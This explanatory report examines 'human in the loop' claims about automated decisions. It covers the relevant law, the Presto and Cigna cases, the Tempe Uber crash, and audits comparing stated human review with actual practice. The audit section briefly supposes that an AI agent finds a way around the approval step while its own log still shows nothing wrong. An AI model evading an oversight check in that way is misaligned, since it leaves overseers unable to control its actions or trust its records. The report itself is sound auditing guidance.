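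Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing the high-risk rules on August 2, 2026, but postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says took effect on July 27. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in the summer that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

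### Human work that Presto left out

A company can also break the law through what it tells the public about its human workers. The clearest example is Presto Automation, an American restaurant technology company that understated the human involvement in Presto Voice, its system for taking drive-through orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that the company had misled investors about the system.

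In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated "human order taking". According to the SEC, the first version of Presto's own technology could not complete any order without a person. It transcribed the customer's speech, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the transcript and entered the order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

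Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If workers abroad entered every one of 100 orders and a restaurant employee had to help with four, the rate would still be 96%. The figure was accurate for restaurant staff, but an investor would naturally have taken it to cover everyone involved.

People inside Presto knew that humans were doing work the company credited to AI. An executive wrote in January 2022 that "with HITL" (humans in the loop), accuracy was "not a major concern". A year later another executive worried that the company was telling investors about 95% accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected the record between October and December 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

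The SEC relied partly on a law against raising money by misstating a material fact or omitting one that investors need to avoid being misled. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. An analyst who followed Presto had not known how much of the work people did, and would have considered that in rating the shares. The SEC did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone, because negligence is enough under that law. The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking its filings and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy.

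Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's finances and cooperation.

### Claiming too much oversight

The same rule could apply to a company that exaggerates its human oversight, although the Presto case doesn't show how a court would treat such a company. Suppose the refund shop tells investors that "a person approves every refund" but leaves out that each approval takes three seconds. The statement is literally true, but the omission could make it misleading if investors take it to mean that the shop is protected against fraud and the shop knows that its clerks miss most bad refunds. The shop would have a better defense if refunds were such a small part of its business that no investor would care.

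The main US law on claims made to customers is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect what they do, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. If a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the company can be liable for the false one.

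That last point makes a vague label riskier than it looks. The shop may not be able to defend "a human in the loop" by saying it meant the people who labeled the agent's training data. If reasonable customers think someone will read their complaint, and buy an expensive kitchen partly for that reason, the shop has a legal problem. It would be much safer to say "We use AI to decide refunds, and a person will review any refusal if you ask", provided that a person does review refusals on request.

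Companies also have reasons to tell different audiences opposite things about human involvement. Uber wanted judges to believe that people made its decisions, while Presto wanted investors to believe that people had no part in taking orders. A lender might be tempted to tell a privacy regulator that its staff decide every application and tell investors that it has automated lending. Both statements could be misleading, and each would be useful evidence against the other.

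The table sets out the main claims and the evidence a company would need to support them.

| Who makes the claim | To whom | Rule it triggers | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender or employer in the EU says that people make its decisions | Applicants, workers and privacy regulators | GDPR Article 22 | Competent reviewers weighed all the relevant data and could change the result, and no automated score effectively settled it beforehand |
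| An employer in the UK says the same | Candidates and the ICO | Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Someone considered each case before the decision took effect, including the rejections |
| A business in California relies on the human involvement exception | Consumers and the state's privacy agency | State rules on automated decision-making technology | Reviewers understood the output, analyzed it with other relevant information and had authority to change the decision |
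| A supplier says that people can oversee its high-risk system | Its business customers and EU authorities | AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests in which overseers interpret results, override them and stop the system safely |
| A company says how much human work its product needs | Investors | US securities law | Figures that count everyone who does the work, including contractors abroad |
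| A shop says that a person checks its decisions | Customers | US law on deceptive practices | Records showing that the checks match what a reasonable customer would expect |

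## How vague labels blur who is responsible

Vague labels also make it hard to work out who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose the refund shop promises that "a human reviews every large refund". The agent then proposes refunding a fraudster $4,000 for an espresso machine that was never returned, and a clerk approves it. The shop never specified who the reviewer was, what they could refuse or how long they had.

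### Everyone can point to someone else

Four people had a part in this payment. The software vendor can point to a line in the contract that tells buyers to have a person check large payments. The shop's owner can point to the manager who ran the refund desk. The manager, who expected 400 refunds a shift, can say the clerk should have refused anything doubtful. The clerk can point to the 72 seconds this left for each refund, and to a screen that showed only an amount and the agent's summary. All four may be telling the truth, but only the clerk's name appears in the log, next to the word "approved".

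The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He still wanted to hold officials individually responsible, judging each by what they contributed and knew, instead of blaming only the person at the top or the organization as a whole.

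Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had also run the reactor for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging, and a worker's attempt to clear it set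 off the accident.

Her other main case shows how a definition can assign blame in advance. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot met that standard, so only the crew could be said to have failed. A refund vendor could do the same by defining its agent as working correctly whenever it refers a payment above $200 to a clerk. Any fraudulent payment above that amount would then be the clerk's error, however convincing the agent made it look.

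Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians had no way of noticing the fault. The public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries, by which time investigators had traced the problem to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame right after a well-publicized accident, before anyone has studied the causes. This is plausible, though she bases it on a handful of famous cases.

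### Why organizations leave the label vague

A label with many meanings lets people choose one after something has gone wrong. Anderson and Fort list ten meanings that writers have given "human in the loop" and eight for "human out of the loop". Under one of the eight, the person is no longer part of the system at all, but under another the person can still retake control. Anderson and Fort also found that writers rarely argue about these definitions and usually start using a different meaning when they need one.

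Organizations can benefit from this without planning to deceive anyone. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them to. When the rules would interfere with the work, organizations keep the two separate, which is called decoupling, and avoid inspecting the work too closely. The refund shop may need a human review policy to satisfy its bank and a clerk who clears 400 refunds a shift to satisfy its customers, and it can have both as long as nobody measures the reviews.

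Vagueness can also be useful. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that an abstract goal lets people with different views work together, since each can read it in their own way. The shop's lawyer, consultant and supplier could all agree to "a human remains in the loop" and start the project, when a fight over the exact wording might have stopped it. But Eisenberg also saw that ambiguity lets people later deny that they meant something specific. The shop can start with a vague phrase, but should replace it with a specific one before the agent starts sending money to customers.

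Wilson and colleagues are less forgiving. They compare humanwashing, the flattering use of phrases like "human in the loop", to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. They suggest asking whether the human in a claim helps to train the system or takes part in live decisions. For live decisions, they also ask what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect, they would call the claim probable humanwashing. This puts the burden of proof on the organization making the claim, which seems right. But "humanwashing" suggests an intention to mislead, and a shop that has never measured how much fraud its clerks catch may sincerely believe they catch it.

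Promises of human oversight may lead governments to approve faulty software. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, because the policies seem to offer protection, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

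Green's examples include the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020. Police arrested him after face recognition software matched his old driver's license photo to video of a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. This was partly true, because detectives were supposed to treat a match only as a lead to investigate. But the explanation also kept blame off the software and the department's decision to use it.

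The first flaw Green identifies fits the evidence from approval prompts and vigilance experiments. The second is harder to establish, because no one can tell from reading a policy whether an agency would have rejected the software without it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed overseers can oversee it. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. This process is slow, but it would make the officials who choose the software justify its use, instead of leaving that to the employee who uses it.

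American policymakers still mostly assume the opposite. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in the current wave of rules for AI in government. Spatola questions the reasoning behind this, which is that accountability "will remain intact" if the system assists and a person reviews the output.

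### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

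Uber's self-driving car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take control. By then the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow gently about 0.2 seconds before impact.

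Vasquez was not supposed to wait for an alert, and nobody can respond to one in 0.2 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. Vasquez had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash and for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on a second phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

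Uber's managers had made her attention more important while doing little to maintain it. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars but meant that person sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving tests. Both companies thought that the two systems' radars might interfere, and there was no mechanism for resolving conflicting brake commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

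Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. Managers therefore knew that some operators were using phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a reward in late 2017 for her performance.

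Uber gave operators like Vasquez clear instructions to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phones. Responsibility for safety was vague higher up in the company. The self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no document that assigned responsibility for assessing risks. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also in charge of safety.

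The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The legal consequences were much more one-sided than these findings. The board does not assign legal blame, and the law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

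| Who | What the NTSB found | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rafaela Vasquez | She was looking at her phone and did not monitor the road | She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation |
| Uber | It removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's braking and rarely checked its operators | Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, and it settled with Herzberg's family |
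| Arizona | It let companies test without reviewing their safety plans | The NTSB recommended that it start reviewing them |

The decision on Uber came first. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to a neighboring county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. She returned the case for a further decision on charges and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

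Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offense in July 2023. Newsday reported that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

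In 2019, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, Elish described the case as a likely moral crumple zone. She noted that within days the police chief had suggested Uber was probably not at fault but had left open the possibility of charging the driver. The findings in the final report fit her definition less well. Vasquez had enough control to prevent the death, and streaming a show for the whole trip is worse than the drifting attention that affects everyone who monitors a machine. She deserved some of the blame. But Uber's managers, who had months to consider the risks, could also have prevented the death in several ways, and no court punished any of the managers.

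Uber's changes after the crash also suggest that the problem went well beyond one operator. The company went back to two people in each car, left Volvo's braking on and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. If Uber had only replaced Vasquez, the next operator would have faced the same long, uneventful drives with nobody checking.

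### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that the public might divide the blame much as the Arizona prosecutors did. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but if a human and a machine both made errors, they blamed the machine less.

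Both the safety driver and the automated system made errors in the Tempe crash. Awad and colleagues found that people blame the machine less when the driver also makes a mistake. They worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faulty software, and suggested that national safety rules would work better than leaving standards to the courts. However, their participants read short descriptions, while jurors hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions.

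Blame can also shift from people to machines. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) compared conversations over an ordinary messaging app with conversations over one that used AI to suggest replies. When a conversation went badly, people held their human partner less responsible if AI had suggested replies, and they placed some of the blame on the AI instead.

The difference may come from the human's role. A backup driver is there to correct the machine, so a crash looks like the driver's failure, whereas nobody expects a person in a chat to supervise the suggested replies. A refund clerk is more like the driver. Neither experiment tested an approval gate, and it would be useful to know whether people blame a clerk less after learning that the clerk had ten seconds to review a refund instead of ten minutes.

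### When naming a person helps

Organizations still have reason to make people responsible for what machines do. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives two reasons for having a human in the loop. The person can spot and correct the system's mistakes, and can also be held accountable, which gives them a reason to prevent mistakes. Rahwan finds it hard to think of an alternative to holding a person accountable, because society has no way to punish an algorithm.

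The second reason depends on the first. The threat of punishment can make a clerk more careful only if the clerk can catch the fraud. A clerk with 72 seconds and no access to the warehouse records can't do much with the extra motivation, except perhaps refuse more honest customers to be safe. Rahwan also doesn't limit accountability to the person at the screen. He includes programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car, and by the same reasoning a shop could hold its manager accountable for the clerk's workload.

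Military command is the usual model for holding someone responsible for decisions they don't individually approve. Horowitz, for example, wants a commander to be accountable for any use of force, even if nobody approves each shot. But commanders accept responsibility before an operation, and they have the authority to delay, change or cancel it. If a company holds someone responsible without giving them similar authority, it makes that person a scapegoat.

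In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that policymakers have to decide what the human is for. A person may be there to correct errors, to keep things running when the system fails, to slow the process down, to treat people with dignity or to take responsibility. These roles need different resources. A clerk who listens to upset customers needs patience and time, while one who looks for fraud needs training and access to records. A shop that hires a clerk for the first job shouldn't blame the clerk for failing at the second.

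The refund shop could replace its vague promise with a rule like this: "The clerk named on the day's schedule decides every refund over $200 before the money leaves. The clerk sees the customer's message, the photographs and the warehouse record, and has at least five minutes for each case. The clerk may refuse any refund or stop the agent, without penalty for an honest mistake." At five minutes each, 80 refunds take six hours and 40 minutes, about a full shift after breaks. If 120 arrive, the manager has to find another clerk or let 40 wait, because rushing the first clerk would break the five-minute minimum.

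The rule also has to cover the people who never see an individual refund:

| Who | What they control | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the agent behaves and what the screen can show | Faults it knew about and did not disclose |
| Owner | Whether the shop uses the agent, and the budget for checking it | Using the agent without paying for the checks it needs |
| Manager | Limits, schedules and the information clerks receive | Errors that clerks missed because they lacked time or information |
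| Clerk | Each refund over $200 | Approving a refund despite having the time and evidence to see that it was wrong |

With these duties in writing, the shop can investigate the $4,000 espresso machine without asking everyone whose fault it was. If the warehouse record was on the screen and the clerk had five minutes, the clerk was careless. If the manager had quietly gone back to 400 refunds a shift, the manager is mainly responsible. If the vendor knew that the screen sometimes failed to load warehouse records and told nobody, the vendor bears much of the blame. More than one of these can be true, in which case the shop can hold several people responsible for different things.

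The person responsible for the mistake also need not be the one who pays for it. At $20 an hour, $4,000 is 200 hours of the clerk's wages. The shop and the vendor can insure against such a loss and change the system that produced it. If fraud costs them nothing because a clerk always takes the blame, they have little reason to do either.

Someone also has to check that people follow the rule. Uber had a clear ban on phones and a camera it could have used to enforce it. The shop should name someone to compare the clerks' actual time per refund with the promised five minutes, and it should not be the manager who sets the schedule.

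## What audits found when they compared claims with practice

An audit of human oversight compares what an organization says its people do with what they actually do. Daily work can differ from the formal rules, a gap called decoupling, so besides the written policy the auditor needs records of the clerks' work and a way to test its quality.

### Turning the claim into statements that could be false

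"A human reviews every large refund" is too vague to check. An auditor would first ask the shop which refunds count as large, who reviews them and what a review involves. The answer then has to become a list of statements that could turn out to be false:

| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A clerk approved every refund over $200 before the money left | Match the bank's payment records against the approval log |
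| The clerk looked at the evidence | See in the screen log whether the clerk opened the photographs and the warehouse record |
| The clerk had enough time | List the time spent on each refund |
| The clerk could refuse | Trace past refusals to see whether the payments stopped, and ask clerks what happened to them afterwards |
| Clerks catch wrong refunds | Mix known errors into the queue and count how many the clerks catch |

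The payment records should come from the bank because the approval software can't show payments that bypassed it. If the agent has found a way to avoid the approval step, the software's log will still show no problems.

The auditor needs the time for each refund because an average can hide rushed reviews. Suppose a clerk approves nine refunds in five seconds each, then leaves the tenth open for 11 minutes while getting coffee. The average is about 70 seconds, which looks reasonable.

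Interviews can explain patterns in the logs. A log might show that a clerk stopped refusing refunds in March, but the auditor may have to ask the clerk to learn that the manager had complained about refusals in February. But clerks may describe the official policy instead of what they actually do, especially if the manager is in the room, so the auditor should compare their answers with the log.

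### Two shops with the same override rate

Many organizations will start with the override rate, which is easy to calculate and which IMDA recommends tracking, but it can be very misleading by itself.

Two shops can have the same override rate even if one misses far more mistakes. Suppose each handles 10,000 refunds a day and its clerks refuse 100 of them, an override rate of 1%. At one shop, the agent makes 100 mistakes and the clerks catch them all. At the other, the agent makes 500 mistakes and the clerks catch only 100, so the shop pays 400 bad refunds a day, or $24,000 at $60 each.

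An auditor can tell careful clerks from careless ones by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. If the auditor seeds 50 wrong refunds at each shop, the careful clerks will catch about 50 and the careless ones about 10. Luck might move the careless shop's result to 5 or 15, but not near 50. Smaller differences are harder to detect, so the auditor would need about 200 seeded errors at each shop to distinguish reliably between clerks who catch 90% of errors and clerks who catch 80%.

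The result also gives an estimate of how often the agent is wrong:

*agent's error rate ≈ override rate ÷ catch rate*

At the careless shop, the agent's estimated error rate is 1% ÷ 0.2 = 5%. Fifty seeded errors are a small sample, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 3% and 9%. Even 3% is three times the 1% a manager would guess by assuming the clerks catch everything.

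This formula assumes that every refusal was correct. If the careless clerks also turned down one valid refund in every 200, they would add about 48 refusals a day and make the agent look worse than it is. The auditor should therefore reread a sample of the refusals as well.

Seeded errors have to resemble real ones, because any clerk will catch an obvious error such as a $9,000 refund for a teaspoon. They also have to be rare, since people detect more targets when targets are common. The software has to cancel any seeded payment that a clerk approves. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the planted commands were suitably rare, at one per session.

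Few published audits check whether a control worked when people used it. Most rely on documents and interviews, which can show that an organization never set up a control or that its staff didn't use the one they had. Showing that staff used a control and it failed is harder, because someone has to check whether their answers were right.

### Controls that did not exist

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes audits of companies that supply hiring software in the UK. Between August 2023 and May 2024, auditors read the companies' policies, interviewed technical and compliance staff, and examined design documents and management records. All the companies had agreed to take part.

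Most of them had people checking the software's results at some point. When this was a formal step, reviewers were trained in what to look for and how to handle problems. Informal checks were inconsistent, and the people doing them typically had no training.

One company had no working check on its search tool, which looked through a large database for people who suited a vacancy. It relied on its customers' recruiters to report bad suggestions, but it had not made this clear to them or given them a way to do it. The company could still have said that the recruiters were in the loop.

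The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. That is an unusually cooperative response, although a company that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it. The ICO later checked the progress of some companies with serious outstanding problems.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found similar gaps in government. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) compared nine algorithms with a list of basic requirements that the court had drawn up the year before because the government had no such list. Three of the nine met every requirement.

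The National Office for Identity Data, for example, used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs. It had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. It also couldn't verify for itself that the judgments were correct, so it is hard to see how anyone there could have overseen the system, whatever their job title. The police did not check for bias in software that predicts where and when incidents are likely.

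The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organizations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. This can undermine human review. The audit describes a rent allowance that software pays automatically if the application meets every condition, while an official decides the unclear cases. The official could read a file carefully and still decide wrongly if someone had altered the applicant's data. The department that awards this allowance was one of those with inadequate IT controls.

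The state secretary for digitization promised to work with the organizations on the problems. The auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with what she intended.

### Controls that people did not use

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, apparently signed off on claim denials with little or no review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the practice using internal documents and interviews with former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for it. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

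Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 at a time in ten seconds.

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Each Cigna denial carried a doctor's signature, so a doctor was in the loop. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told reporters that these claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

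Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had received their care before the review. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. Without another explanation for the 1.2 seconds, the documents are strong evidence that the doctors weren't reading patients' files.

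The documents are much weaker evidence of how many denials were wrong. Matching a diagnosis against a list could give the right decision most of the time. The investigation follows one patient, Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A Cigna doctor denied the claim, and a second upheld the denial on appeal, partly because van Terheyden had no record of the deficiency that the test was meant to find. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

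Counting successful appeals wouldn't give an error rate either. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and those patients appealed at that rate, Cigna would receive 1,500 appeals from them. To measure the error rate, an auditor would need independent doctors to read the files for a random sample of denials.

According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued the company in California, alleging that it had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

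British employers seem to have had a less extreme version of the same problem. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that many of them were probably automating decisions without realizing it, based on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

The suppliers' claims may have contributed to this mistake. In the earlier audits, the ICO found that the tools' makers intended them only to support human recruiters, but employers can use a tool in ways its makers didn't intend. The employers in the later work weren't necessarily customers of those suppliers, but no supplier can guarantee that a recruiter will read the applications.

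An example in the ICO's *Key findings* shows why recruiters might not review every application themselves. A company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take one person 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Employers buy recruitment software to avoid this work. The ICO noticed the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement most when employers were rejecting people. It also found that many employers already had ways for candidates to contest a decision and have a person intervene, which it considered a good basis for improvement.

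### Controls that people used and that failed

The clearest measurement of a failed review concerns officials who checked companies' paperwork under New York City's Local Law 144. The law, in force since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias each year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

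In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. City staff had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies' audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

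This is the same test as having a second employee reread a clerk's approvals. It is less certain than seeding errors because the second reader can also be wrong, and nobody had ruled on the 17 potential violations. But a gap this large is hard to explain by differences of opinion. The state auditors blamed the gap partly on staff ignoring controls. Staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

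The auditors also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software. They knew where each call should go, so the calls worked much like seeded errors. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

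The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The test calls weaken this defense considerably, because if most complaints never reach the department, a low number is little evidence that employers are obeying the law. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up ways to look for unreported violations, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the auditors had found.

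The audits this law requires compare how often the hiring software passes applicants from different groups. They do not check whether recruiters read the applications. Even if the law were perfectly enforced, an employer could post an audit that shows no bias for software whose rejections nobody reviews.

### When the two sides disagree

For some systems, the available evidence doesn't establish whether the human control works. The UK Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, uses software called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend cases for action. After a year of freedom of information requests, the campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the department's internal documents. The documents, described in *Automating the hostile environment*, show that officials have to write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept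 one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) settled a dispute over how much the Home Office had to disclose, in the department's favor. During the dispute, the Home Office said that staff may accept or reject any recommendation, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for either. It also said that an official who accepts a recommendation still has to enter the action in another system to carry it out, and that the department checks a random sample of data from the software's features or rules every year.

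The Information Commissioner accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But the commissioner was ruling on the release of documents, and relied on user guides and the department's explanations. The ruling contains no figures for how often officials accept recommendations or how long they take. The annual checks, as the department describes them, seem to test the software more than the people who use it.

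The two sides disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International cites training materials that mention deportations and conditions for people on immigration bail. The Home Office says the software only suggests which case to work on next and does not recommend whether to grant someone bail.

Both accounts could be accurate about human review, because officials may be free to reject a recommendation and still find it easier to accept. If accepting takes ten seconds and explaining a rejection takes three minutes, an official with a long queue has a reason to agree even without a target. The documents are good evidence of this pressure, but they do not show how often officials accepted recommendations because of it. Computer Weekly reported that the group filed a 94-page complaint about such "design nudges" in August 2025.

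The Home Office could settle much of this by publishing the share of recommendations that officials reject and by testing staff with recommendations it knows are wrong. It could also make approving and rejecting take equal effort by asking reviewers to write a justification before doing either, as IMDA suggests for high-risk actions.

The stakes are much higher in the dispute over Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army. On April 3, 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024), their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

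Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes one officer as saying that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, to check that the person was male. This could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. Four days later, UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman had defended using Lavender to collect and analyze information about alleged targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes an army statement that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify each target.

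These accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less clearly over the human review. The army described what analysts must do, while the officer described what at least one person did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) likewise finds the two sides partly consistent, and treats what happens after the machine's initial screening as the main legal and ethical issue. An auditor would want to know which files analysts opened, how long they took and how many targets they rejected. The army has not given outsiders access to this information, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without it. The six officers' accounts are enough to justify an investigation, but one officer's figure of 20 seconds can't be treated as the army's average review time.

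### Why these cases don't give a rate

None of this evidence can establish what share of organizations with a human in the loop have one who does the job, mainly because of how the cases were chosen.

ProPublica's investigation establishes that Cigna denied claims in 1.2 seconds, and on what scale, but not how common the practice is elsewhere. Reporters look into a company because someone has told them that something is wrong. A reporter with the right documents would write much the same article whether one insurer in ten did this or only one in 1,000. Insurance executives did tell ProPublica that similar systems had existed throughout the industry, which is a reason to look further but doesn't show how many insurers used them.

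The way cases were selected limits what these findings show about wider practice. The Dutch auditors picked algorithms with a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse, so six failures out of nine doesn't mean that two-thirds of government algorithms fail. The British employers volunteered, and the ICO says that its work with them was not an audit. Volunteers might be more careful than other employers, in which case practice elsewhere is worse. In New York, city staff reviewed only companies that had already posted a bias audit.

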